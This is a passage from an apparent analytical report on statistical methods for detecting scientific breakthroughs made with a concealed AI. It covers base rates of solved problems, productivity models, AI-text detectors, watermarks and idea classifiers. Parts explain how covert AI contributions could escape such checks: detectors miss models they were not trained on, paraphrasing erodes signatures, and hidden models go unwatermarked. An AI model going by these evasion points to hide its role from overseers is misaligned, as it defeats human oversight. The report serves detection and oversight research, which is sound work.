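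Turk and Polson tried to improve on Regan's test. His z-score depends on the total number of moves that match the engine's, so it can't show whether a player did best in the hardest positions. Their test looks for this pattern and updates the evidence after every game without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm. In simulated matches of 40 games of 40 moves each, it caught 79% of cheats who had help with 12 moves a game and all of those who had help with 20. It caught almost none who had help with five or fewer. They used only artificial data, so these figures may not hold for real players. They warn that failing to reach the test's threshold is not evidence of innocence.

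This weakness would be worse in science. A mathematician may need an AI for only one construction, and a chemist for only the first molecule. They would do the rest of the work themselves, so it would look human.

### What carries over to science

Regan and Haworth thought their method would transfer to other settings in which people choose between options with well-defined values. A chemist's work comes fairly close to this when it involves repeatedly picking compounds from a fixed list and later measuring how well each one works, but a single discovery does not.

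Regan can run a known engine on the positions the player faced, but an observer who suspects a covert lead has no access to the AI in question. The observer could use a public model instead, but the Feller case suggests that even a slightly different engine can weaken the evidence. Regan's method also treats the judging engine's evaluations as correct, so if a player secretly used a stronger engine, some of its best moves would count as mistakes. The test can therefore separate human play from engine play, but it is badly suited to separating a public engine from a better secret one.

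A discovery also gives investigators too few decisions to analyze. Chess players leave a complete record of hundreds of moves, and anyone can list the alternatives to each. A paper usually presents only the route that worked, and readers rarely learn which others the authors considered.

Scientists also have no equivalent of a chess rating. A mathematician's publications and prizes can't be converted into a probability of proving a particular theorem this year. Even chess ratings mislead when someone improves quickly. Official ratings froze during the pandemic while young players kept getting better, and many of them came under unjustified suspicion. Regan corrected for this by adding about 15 points a month to teenagers' ratings, but nobody has a similar correction for a gifted young researcher with three papers.

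It is also hard to find unaided human work for comparison. Regan fits his model to games played in person, where he believes cheating is rare. In the mathematics papers that De Bie checked, at least a third of the author teams had used AI for the mathematics, so recent papers are a poor sample of unaided work. Older papers are less likely to have involved AI, but they were written when the open problems and available tools were different.

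The test's precautions apply to scientific discoveries better than its formulas do. An observer should ask how likely these people were to solve this problem without AI. A result that several groups were about to reach is weak evidence of hidden help, like a forced move in chess. The observer should choose a measure before looking at the suspicious case, try it on work known to be human, and count every team and result that could have caught their attention. Even then, a z-score of 5 for a discovery would not mean the same as in chess, because Regan has millions of trials showing how often honest play produces extreme scores, and science has no comparable record of honest discoveries.

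## Testing whether a team or field produces too many breakthroughs

Counting solved problems can give an observer a rough substitute for Regan's record of honest chess play. The count means little without a base rate, the frequency of such discoveries when nobody is hiding an AI's role.

### Counting from a fixed list

A list of open problems drawn up years ago fixes what to count before any team or year looks suspicious, and it also settles which problems matter.

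*How much has discovery accelerated?*, a research note from August 2026, uses five such lists. The researchers had AI agents collect dated records of discoveries, then looked for a change of slope around January 2026, when they thought the effects of AI might begin to show. They counted every discovery, whether or not anyone credited an AI with it. This suits a search for hidden AI contributions, because the total would include them.

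| List | Size | Solved by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's problems (1900) | 28 questions | 12, the last in 1998 |
| Smale's problems (1998) | 18 | 5, including the Jacobian conjecture in 2026 |
| Millennium Prize Problems (2000) | 7 | 1 |
| The Open Problems Project (computational geometry) | 78 | 17, of which 13 by 2010 |
| Ben Green's open problems (since 2018) | 101 questions | 13 from 2019 to 2025, then 2 and half of another in 2026 |

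AI helped with three of the 2026 results: the Jacobian conjecture, one of Green's problems and half of another. The authors call this weak evidence of acceleration, and the earlier rate of solutions supports that view. About 1.9 problems on Green's list had been solved each year. If solutions arrived independently at that rate, three or more would come in about 28% of years and about 13% of eight-month periods.

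Solutions to problems in the Open Problems Project have slowed, as tends to happen with a fixed list, because people solve the easier problems first. An observer who used the early pace as the base rate would expect too many solutions later and could miss a real surplus.

### The autumn of 2026

A few months later the evidence was no longer weak. Two Millennium problems, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, were solved between September and November, when only one had been solved in the previous 26 years. Both are also on Smale's list, and the Riemann hypothesis is on Hilbert's as well, so adding the counts from all three lists would give five solved problems instead of two.

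One of the flattest series in the August note, the best known bound on the matrix multiplication exponent, also fell. The exponent measures how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Mathematicians lowered the bound from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only another 0.0024 in total, to 2.371339. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved in November that the exponent is exactly 2.25. That drop is about 50 times as large as the previous six combined.

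Pagel also used Wikipedia's page of unsolved problems to count how many famous problems people had solved each year. From 2015 to 2025 they solved an average of about three a year, none with AI. In 2026 they solved 13, all with AI, though three of these were not yet on Wikipedia's list. At a steady rate of three a year, 13 or more would occur by chance in about one year out of 60,000.

AI had plainly changed the rate, but nobody had hidden its role. To look for hidden contributions, an observer can subtract the results that openly credit an AI and compare the remainder with the old base rate. Here the remainder was zero, compared with the usual three, so the most famous problems showed no surplus of supposedly human work that hidden AI use could explain. Less famous problems are harder to check this way, because many more people solve them and fewer disclose how.

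The largest batch of openly credited results came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. Complete computer-checked proofs accompanied 42%. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, so an observer should wait a little before counting a new batch.

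### Old solutions on the Erdős site

The famous lists of open problems are too short for monthly counts, but Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left well over a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom has been collecting them on a website since 2023. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" from January 2024 to August 2025, or about 5.6 a month. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* uses the site's database and reports 171 such changes in the twelve months from October 2025, or about 14 a month. On these numbers, mathematicians and their AIs were solving problems two and a half times as fast as before.

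Many of the Erdős problems newly marked as solved had been solved years earlier. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, posted what he believed was the first solution to an Erdős problem found entirely by a language model. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had solved the problem in 1977. In January, a team led by Google DeepMind ran the company's Gemini model on 700 problems that the site listed as open. It found new solutions to four and forgotten solutions to nine. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported early in 2026 that AI had helped move about 100 problems to the solved column since October, mostly by searching the literature. One solution was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose writer had not noticed that it solved the problem.

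If nine in every thirteen changes were old solutions, only four or five of the site's 14 a month would be new. That is below the earlier figure of 5.6, though that figure also includes some old solutions. The true share is probably lower than nine in thirteen, since a first search of the literature finds the most old solutions. But old solutions could still account for a large part of the apparent acceleration.

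The totals are misleading in two other ways. Willems's table includes 54 problems that were already solved when they joined the list, so the number of solutions rises without any new ones being found. The dates record when Bloom's database changed, not necessarily when a problem was solved. The table has no changes for the first 17 days of October, although OpenAI's release that month solved many Erdős problems.

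*How much has discovery accelerated?* tried dating each solution by the year of the paper that Bloom cites. This gave an expected rise in 2026, but also one in 2024 that its authors could not explain. Someone who already suspected secret AI use could easily have attributed the 2024 rise to it.

Bloom has since helped to make a cleaner list. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures that Bloom picked from the 652 problems still open in August. A solution to any of the 68 would deserve a paper in a high-level journal, and no solution should immediately give another. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, sets of whole numbers in which every pair has a different sum, so one new insight might still settle several at once. Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

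Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AIs had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's release. When Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models $300 to spend on each conjecture, the best, GPT-6 Astra, solved 3% and the others solved none. If a group of mathematicians had announced a dozen of these solutions as their own, an observer could have compared the claim with a dated list of conjectures, a record of earlier successes and a measured score for AI.

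### A team with four results in a year

For a single team the base rate is a small number, and small numbers vary a lot by luck. Suppose a team that would normally produce 0.5 major results a year, or one every two years, produces four in one year. The simplest model is the Poisson distribution, which applies to events that happen independently at a constant average rate *λ*. The probability of exactly *k* results is

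P(*k*) = e^(−*λ*) *λ*^*k* / *k*!.

With *λ* = 0.5, the probabilities of zero, one, two and three results are 0.607, 0.303, 0.076 and 0.013. They add up to 0.9982, which leaves a 0.18% chance of four or more. That chance is small for any one team, but among 2,000 such teams, an average of about 3.5 would produce four or more results each year without hidden help, just as a few honest chess players reach extreme scores by chance.

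The model also treats all 2,000 teams as equally productive, and no field is like that. Real teams show overdispersion, meaning more variation between them than pure chance around a common average would give. The negative binomial distribution allows for this by giving each team its own long-run rate. If the average rate is *μ*, the variance of the yearly count is

*μ* + *μ*² / *r*,

where the shape *r* is small when teams are very unequal. An average of 0.5 and a shape of 0.5 give a variance of 1, twice the Poisson figure. Half the teams then have a long-run rate below 0.23 results a year, and one in twenty has a rate above 1.9.

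| Major results in one year | Teams out of 2,000, Poisson | Teams out of 2,000, negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,213 | 1,414 |
| 1 | 607 | 354 |
| 2 | 152 | 133 |
| 3 | 25 | 55 |
| 4 or more | 3.5 | 44 |

The chance of four or more results rises to 2.2%, more than twelve times the chance under the Poisson model. The two models give nearly the same number of teams with two results, but an observer would be looking at the teams with the most. The likelihood ratio shrinks by the same factor. Even if a hidden AI made four results certain, a year like this could be at most 45 times more probable with the AI than without it, compared with about 570 times under the Poisson model.

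A shape of 0.5 is an assumption, and an observer should estimate it from data on comparable teams from before capable AI existed. Research on scientific productivity supports a very unequal distribution. In *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (1926), Alfred Lotka counted papers by chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with *n* papers was roughly 1/*n*² of the number with one. By that rule, about 17% of those who publish anything have four papers or more. Among teams with at least one result, the share with four or more is 7.6% in the negative binomial example and 0.4% in the Poisson one. The comparison is loose because Lotka counted papers over many years rather than major results in one year, but it suggests that the Poisson model greatly understates how much scientists differ in productivity.

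The physicist William Shockley suggested why some researchers publish far more than others in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957). Publishing a paper takes several abilities, such as choosing a good problem, recognising a result and knowing when to stop, and a weakness in any of them makes the others less useful. If output is proportional to the product of eight such abilities, someone who is 50% better at each will produce 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much.

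Extreme output also predates useful AI. Ioannidis, Klavans and Boyack found over 9,000 people who had published more than 72 papers in a single year between 2000 and 2016 (*Thousands of scientists publish a paper every five days*, 2018). Most were physicists in very large collaborations that list every member as an author on every paper. 265 people remained after the three researchers excluded these physicists and names that the database could not reliably tell apart.

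A team's own history can narrow the estimate. In the negative binomial example, a team that produced *k* results in the previous *n* years has an expected rate of (0.5 + *k*) / (1 + *n*) results per year. A team with two results in the previous five years has an expected rate of 0.42 and a 0.3% chance of producing four or more this year. A team with ten results in those five years has an expected rate of 1.75 and an 11.5% chance, so four theorems from that team would be far less surprising.

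This calculation assumes that a team's rate stays the same from year to year, but people often have runs of unusually good work. *Hot streaks in artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Wang, Sinatra et al., 2018) covers artists, film directors and about 20,000 scientists. Around 90% of the scientists had at least one streak, typically lasting about four years, in which their work had much more impact than usual, though they did not publish more papers during it. A streak can therefore produce a sudden cluster of major results while total output looks normal, so 0.3% is too low for the quieter team.

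### Results scattered across a field

If the credit is spread across many front teams, as in Tegmark's story, each team's record can look ordinary, and the surplus appears only in the field's total. Suppose a field normally produces 100 results a year. If they arrive independently, the standard deviation is √100, or 10. Fifteen hidden AI results would bring the total to 115, but chance alone would produce a total at least that high in about one year in 13. Fifty would bring it to 150, five standard deviations above normal, and chance alone would produce a total that high roughly once in half a million years.

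A small surplus can still become detectable if it continues. After *n* years, 15 extra breakthroughs a year give a z-score of 15*n* / √(100*n*), or 1.5√*n*, which reaches 3 after four years. This requires a base rate that holds steady for four years, which few fields currently have.

Real totals also vary more than the square root suggests. On the Erdős site, monthly changes averaged 14 over Willems's twelve full months but ranged from 3 to 28. The variance is about six times what a Poisson model predicts, partly because updates come in batches. If the field in the example were equally uneven, its standard deviation would be about 25, and the 50 extras would have a z-score of only 2.

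Counting only important results makes an excess easier to detect. Seven hidden AI solutions would go unnoticed among 100 ordinary ones. But if all seven solved famous problems, of which people used to solve three a year, they would bring the year's total to ten, which would happen by chance only about once in 900 years.

In software security, the total number of vulnerability notices has risen far more than the number that credit AI. *How much has discovery accelerated?* reports that Microsoft issued 1,243 notices in all of 2025 and 1,927 by 11 August 2026, about two and a half times the previous year's pace. Only 26 of the 2026 notices mentioned AI. Microsoft has said that AI is helping defenders find more flaws, so the missing credits are not a sign of concealment. Counting only credits would have missed most of the change, but the total doesn't show which flaws an AI found or how much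 of the rise came from people searching harder.

A count can include only the breakthroughs that an AI's owner releases. The August note found no clear acceleration in seven measures of how efficiently computers solve various problems. The note calls this puzzling, because researchers had reported that even a simple model could make progress on such problems cheaply. One explanation it considers is that AI companies keep their efficiency discoveries to themselves. The public record would look equally flat whether companies were withholding discoveries or had made none.

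### The moving baseline

Public AI raises everyone's output, so a base rate from 2020 no longer describes what an ordinary team can do. Researchers submitted 377 combinatorics papers to arXiv in January 2026 and 743 in July. That is an average increase of about 61 papers each month, while a monthly count of 743 would typically vary by only about 27 by chance. More papers need not mean more discoveries, but an error in estimating growth like this could easily hide a secret contribution or be mistaken for one.

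In the team example, if public AI doubles the average from 0.5 to 1 result a year and leaves the shape parameter at 0.5, the chance of four or more results in a year rises from 2.2% to 8%. The expected number of such teams among 2,000 rises from 44 to about 160.

Some of those teams would look very odd judged by their credentials. Wouter van Doorn works for a customer-support company and told Quanta Magazine that AI deserves most of the credit for many of his recent papers. Price studied some mathematics at college but dropped out, and says he cannot verify the solutions he gets from chatbots. He still co-authored a paper with the Fields medallist Terence Tao and others that solved one of the more significant Erdős problems. Until OpenAI solved the unit distance problem in May 2026, Bloom had been surprised that most new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates with public models, not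 from companies with better ones. If an unlikely author suddenly succeeds, there is therefore reason to suspect public AI first.

Cost is no obstacle either. In May, a Google DeepMind team solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars per attempt. At $300 per attempt, that is about $12,000 per success. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI produced most of its October results with a single prompt to a single AI agent, so a small staff is no longer a reason to think a large output is impossible.

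Published AI results also raise human output by giving people new ideas to work with. Within weeks of OpenAI's result on the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another old conjecture. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to do all sorts of new things with the ideas in the 372 October papers once they understand them. Such published ideas can explain a burst of human results after a release, without any secret use of AI.

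The right baseline depends on which explanations the observer wants to distinguish. Comparing a team with similar teams from before capable AI can help distinguish human work from AI work, but not public AI from stronger AI. That requires a comparison with present-day teams that have the same tools and similar budgets. A team far above the old rate but ordinary by current standards probably used the same AI as everyone else. There is reason to suspect secret access to stronger AI only if the team also produces more breakthroughs than its AI-using peers, and even then luck or talent could explain the difference.

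Those peers are hard to find in practice, because more than half of De Bie's mathematics papers had no statement about AI. The observer may have to compare the team with all groups of similar size in the same field and month. Some of those groups use little AI, so their average will be somewhat too low and the team will look slightly more suspicious than it should.

### Breadth, failures and missing steps

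A very wide range of discoveries can be suspicious even when their number is not. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* lists OpenAI's ten results of August 2026, which came from one internal model and ranged from sphere packing and group theory to quantum games and the difficulty of lattice problems. That range would be suspicious if three people suddenly published the results, but not if a large institute did, since it employs specialists in many fields.

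A single technique can also work in fields that seem unrelated. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He found it in two of OpenAI's October solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart", according to a comment in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). A team with one powerful method may honestly produce results in many fields, so observers should count the separate methods a team has mastered as well as the fields it has published in.

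The public record normally contains hardly any failures, although such a record can look suspicious too. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* cites a database in which AI attempts on Erdős problems succeeded only 1 to 2% of the time. At 2%, four successes would come with about 196 failures that nobody would expect to see published. Human mathematicians rarely publish their dead ends, and AI companies often haven't either. When OpenAI announced its ten results, Willison (2026) noted that it hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success. In October the company gave a figure of about 4,000 problems, of which the 372 are 9%. A lack of published failures is about equally likely under all three explanations, so it should hardly change an observer's estimate.

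Missing intermediate papers are a little more informative. Hard problems are usually solved in stages, with partial results published along the way. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. A human team that published a full solution without any earlier partial results would be unusual, but there are honest precedents. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in near-total secrecy for about seven years before announcing a proof in 1993. Yitang Zhang had published almost nothing for more than a decade when he proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other.

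Some problems have no intermediate papers because few people worked on them. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. A counterexample may not need long preparation either, since one construction can settle the question. Of OpenAI's 372 October results, 78 were counterexamples. The gap deserves more attention when the problem is famous, many specialists have published partial results on it, and the new proof is long and builds on none of the team's earlier work.

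## Testing the writing and the ideas for signs of AI

Counting a team's breakthroughs can draw attention to the team but can't show where any one paper came from. The quickest way to examine a single paper is to run it through an AI-text detector. The result is easy to misread because the detector tests only the wording, while the observer wants to know whether AI made the discovery.

### Text, idea and work

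An observer has to distinguish who wrote the text, who had the idea and who did the work. A biologist with shaky English may ask a model to rewrite a paper about an entirely human discovery. A mathematician who got the key construction from a model may write the paper without AI. A team may come up with an idea itself and leave the coding and experiments to an AI.

Real papers often mix human and AI contributions. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026), a study of how to detect AI-written mathematics, describes in unusual detail how its researchers used AI. They proposed the research questions, although some of their ideas emerged from discussions with AI. Claude models helped to write the code, schedule the training runs and compute the results. The researchers drafted most of the main text and had a model polish it, but a model wrote most of the first draft of the appendix. A detector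 that flagged the appendix would be right, but the flag wouldn't show who had thought of the project.

### Vocabulary across a whole literature

Scientists began using the word "delve" far more often soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) measured such changes in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, using a method modelled on excess-mortality studies. In 14 million biomedical abstracts, they compared each word's frequency in 2024 with a projection from its frequency in 2021 and 2022. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected. The excess words during the pandemic were mostly topical, such as "lockdown", but in 2024 nearly all were stylistic. The researchers concluded that AI had processed at least 10% of that year's abstracts.

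Two of them returned to the problem with a better estimate. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, give the word "these" as an example. It occurred in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, against an expected 33%. The gap of 17 percentage points is a minimum for AI use, but too low a one, because AI also edited some abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway. If *β* is the share of abstracts that AI edited, *q* the observed frequency, and *p*ₕ and *p*ₐ the frequencies in human and AI-edited text, then

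*q* = (1 − *β*)*p*ₕ + *β* *p*ₐ.

Nobody can observe *p*ₐ directly, but it can't exceed 1, so

*β* ≥ (*q* − *p*ₕ) / (1 − *p*ₕ).

For "these" this gives 0.17/0.67, or 25%. Holzwarth and her colleagues then count the papers that contain at least one word from a larger set, and choose the set that gives the highest reliable minimum. In simulations, the result was within two percentage points of the known answer.

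The method gives 52% for the full text of biomedical papers from 2024, 77% for 2025 and 89% for December 2025. For passages of equal length, the December 2025 estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections, where authors record what they did. For all of 2025, it was 37% for countries where most people speak English natively and 72% for other countries.

These figures assume that human vocabulary followed its old trend for three years, which it may not have. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports that people now use words typical of AI in spontaneous speech. Some writers avoid "delve" for fear of looking like a chatbot. Holzwarth and her colleagues think direct AI editing has a larger effect than either of these changes. In a publisher's survey in mid-2025, over 70% of respondents used AI for writing assistance,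 which supports an estimate of this size.

Even an exact estimate for the whole literature would be very weak evidence about any one paper. If AI edited 68% of abstracts in December 2025, as the same study estimates, the equation above gives "these" a frequency of about 58% in AI-edited abstracts. The word is therefore only 1.8 times as likely to appear in an AI-edited abstract as in a human-written one. Searching a full paper for any word on a long list is worse, since 83% of papers already contained at least one of 251 marker words in 2022. Za'rou (2026) simulated a simple screen of this kind on manuscripts by second-language authors, and the screen flagged 62% of them.

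A reference to a nonexistent paper is better evidence about a single text. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that four large collections of papers gained about 147,000 such references in 2025, mostly a few per paper and in papers that otherwise looked sound. But an invented reference only suggests that someone let an AI handle the bibliography and didn't check it.

### Detectors for single texts

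Some detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each word is, since AI text tends to favour likely words. Others are classifiers, which learn the difference from thousands of human and AI passages. Both kinds give a text a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold chosen by the detector's maker or user. A higher threshold flags less human writing by mistake but misses more AI writing.

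The commercial classifier Pangram is among the most widely used. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, used a version that cuts a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI text, and flags those above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of flagged windows, so a score of 100% doesn't mean that an AI wrote every word. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) objects more generally that such percentages are a program's output, and that nobody has independently established the share of AI text they seem to report.

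Three recent tests give a fair picture of the error rates. Epoch AI, a research institute, had three AI models write short passages from a brief prompt or in imitation of a particular author. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models rewrite 4,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018. Huang and her colleagues removed proofs from old mathematics papers and had 15 models write replacements. They also built a detector, SnapJudge, which reads an image of the page and so keeps the layout of the formulas.

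| Test | Detector | Human text flagged | AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, scientific passages, brief prompt | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 165 | 0% |
| Epoch AI, scientific passages, imitated style | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 165 | 25% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno, rewritten abstracts | Pangram 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5% to 79.8%, depending on the model |
| Huang and colleagues, proofs by leading models, PDF text | Pangram 4 | 1 passage | 68% |
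| Huang and colleagues, proofs by leading models, page images | SnapJudge | 0.1% (set in advance) | 8% |

The best detectors now rarely flag human writing as AI, at least on these samples, but how much AI text they miss depends heavily on which model wrote it. Nakajima and Mizuno also trained detectors, set to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models caught at least 85% of the next model's rewrites in 18 cases out of 20. But they caught only 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 4% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary had changed most from their predecessors'. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer caught 97%. Outsiders looking for a covert lead have no text from the secret model to train on, so its writing could pass as human even if its style were highly distinctive.

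Using many detectors at once doesn't solve the problem of false positives, because each one adds another chance of flagging human writing. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors side by side, 12% of the human abstracts were flagged by at least one.

Detectors also have trouble distinguishing text that AI wrote from text that it only improved. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 80% of abstracts that an AI had only refined, and its competitor GPTZero flagged nearly half. When NeurIPS asked a model to proofread or lightly copy-edit ten human passages, Pangram flagged none of them. Ten passages are too few to be conclusive, and the two tests may have asked for different amounts of rewriting. Huang and her colleagues say their main detectors can't yet reliably separate polished text from generated text. They trained another version to do so, which worked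 on test data but hardly ever classed passages from recent arXiv papers as polished. They suspect that authors now let AI do more than polish.

NeurIPS ran its checks because its track for position papers, which argue for a view, required people to do the writing. Pangram gave a score of 100% to 28% of the 2026 submissions, and to none of 159 papers from a comparable conference held before ChatGPT. The organisers rejected 178 submissions and requested evidence that another 123 had followed the rule. The same rule allowed AI in the research, so authors could get an argument from a model, write it up themselves and comply.

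### Authors writing in a second language

Early detectors often mistook the work of people writing in a second language for AI output. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 test of seven detectors on English-exam essays by Chinese students. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the essays as AI-generated. Plain vocabulary and simple sentences make a text predictable, and several detectors used predictability as a sign of AI.

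The problem persists in many free detectors. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, obtained 135,389 manuscripts by second-language writers from an editing company, each with the version its human editor had corrected. On the original manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which they treat as human-written, 13 open detectors had false-positive rates ranging from 0.0% to 100.0%. Human editing raised the rate for one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25% to 32% and lowered it for another, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. The writers and their ideas were the same before and after editing, so the detectors were reacting to style.

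Commercial products appear to do much better. Pangram reports a false-positive rate of 0.02% for its detector on longer texts by second-language writers, against 1.4% for its competitor Turnitin. These are the vendor's own figures, but the independent tests in the table also found very few false positives. An observer should find out which detector an accusation is based on before giving it any weight, especially when the accused author is not a native speaker.

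### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's choice of words. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary into two halves before each new word, and the model slightly favours the half called the green list. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green words. Ordinary text should contain about half. If a text of *T* words contains *G* green ones, the z-score is

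*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4).

A 200-word passage with 140 green words has a z-score of about 5.7, which human text would reach by chance less than once in 100 million passages if each word were independent. Such a score can be far stronger evidence than a classifier's verdict, but it weakens as people revise the text. If an author replaced half the words, the expected score would fall to about 2.8 or lower.

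Checking for a watermark requires the developer's cooperation, which is the larger difficulty for an observer. Only a developer can add the watermark, and whoever holds the key decides who may check for it. An owner who is hiding a model has no reason to watermark its output, so a missing watermark is not evidence that people wrote the text.

### Telling AI ideas from human ones

An AI's idea might still be detectable after someone has rewritten every sentence describing it. Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025), in *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, tested this with 846 papers from five leading computer science conferences. The papers dated from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT, so their ideas were human. The researchers had language models extract the problem each paper addressed and propose their own solution, which gave a human idea and an AI idea for every problem.

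Published papers and chatbot answers look so different that telling them apart would have been too easy, so a model first summarised both in three paragraphs. Over four further stages, models repeatedly paraphrased the summaries, sometimes briefly, sometimes in technical detail and sometimes for non-experts. The same model rewrote the human idea and the AI idea in each pair, so that both were phrased in similar ways. At each stage, the researchers trained classifiers to distinguish the human ideas from the AI ones.

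They measured success by the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision, *P*, is the share of the ideas labelled as AI that really came from an AI. Recall, *R*, is the share of all the AI ideas that the classifier found. Then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

which is high only if both are high. The researchers calculated it for AI ideas and again for human ideas, averaged the two and multiplied by 100. With equal numbers of each, random guessing scores about 50.

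The best classifier scored 92.3 on the first summaries and 83.4, 70.9, 65.1 and 63.2 at the four later stages. If it misclassified human and AI ideas equally often, an "AI" verdict had a likelihood ratio of about 12 at the first stage and 1.7 at the last. Paraphrasing for non-experts lowered the score the most.

Much of the early success in detecting AI came from wording. A simple word-based method scored 77 on the first summaries, using words such as "adaptive", "hybrid" and "dynamically" as signs of AI. The success that remained at the end may reflect the ideas themselves, but it could also come from leftover vocabulary or a difference in date. Dates could matter because the models had access to research published after 2021 and may have proposed methods that the human authors could not have used.

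The study also used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Current models may have weaker or different tendencies. The AI ideas were also untested first answers, whereas a team hiding an AI's discovery would publish an idea that had worked, so 63 is at best a rough guide for such an idea.

### Whether editors and reviewers notice

Some experiments bear on whether human readers at journals would notice an AI author. A journal invited Rachel So, a fictional scholar created by Monperrus and colleagues, to review for it about five months after her first paper appeared. The team declined. Her papers, on topics such as ghost authorship and the detection of AI-written papers, were generated first by an automated literature-review system and later by an agent running on Claude. The AI search engine Perplexity ranked one of them as its top source on journals' AI policies.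 The team never submitted a manuscript to a journal, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have fooled an editor.

Sakana AI's system, The AI Scientist, chooses an idea, writes and runs the code, analyses the results and drafts the manuscript. According to The Decoder's *AI-generated paper passes peer review before planned withdrawal*, the company submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, with the organisers' cooperation. One received an average rating of 6.33, just above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it as planned. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), who describe the system in *Nature*, note that workshops set a substantially lower bar than the main conference.

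One acceptance out of three is a small result, and later systems have produced far more papers. *FARS* (2026) reports 282 expert reviews of 140 papers from another fully automated system and calls the output "reviewable and occasionally strong". But reviewers in these experiments were judging quality, and a referee who thinks a paper is good has no particular reason to ask who wrote it. Kretschmer found that even empty proofs could get good scores at SODA if the paper had a polished introduction. Acceptance by a journal is therefore hardly any evidence that people did the work.

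### How much a flag should count

In biomedicine, a flag for AI editing is almost no evidence that AI made the discovery. If AI edits 89% of ordinary papers, a perfect detector of AI editing would flag 89% of human discoveries. Even if it flagged every hidden AI discovery, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.1.

Mathematicians have taken up AI writing more slowly, so a flag means a little more there. Huang and colleagues sampled arXiv papers from each month and tested one passage of prose and one proof from each paper. In August 2026 their detector flagged 23.1% of the prose passages in mathematics and 17.6% of the proofs, compared with almost none before 2023. Suppose half of the teams hiding an AI's discovery write their papers without AI, the other half let an AI write them, and a detector catches AI writing three times out of four. The detector would then flag 37.5% of the hidden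 cases and about 23% of human discoveries, for a likelihood ratio of 1.6. An observer who began with a 10% probability that an AI made the discovery would move to about 15% after a flag and about 8% after a clean result. The even split is a guess, and a clean result means less if teams are more careful to avoid detection.

A flagged proof deserves a closer look than a flagged introduction, because in mathematics the written argument is a large part of the work. But the detector can't show who found the argument. Huang and her colleagues found that their detector flagged correct and incorrect AI proofs at nearly the same rate, and flagged none of the human proofs that a model had judged wrong. It was responding to how the proofs were written, so the structure of the reasoning needs a separate test.

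Detectors can't help distinguish the work of public AI from that of something stronger, since a team with a secret model could use a public one for the writing. If the owner later released the secret model, investigators could train a detector on its text and recheck the old papers, which might help a little. In Nakajima and Mizuno's tests, detectors trained on a given model typically caught 99.9% of that model's rewrites. But one trained on GPT-4o also caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, so a match might not identify which model had worded the paper.

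## Testing the style of mathematical proofs

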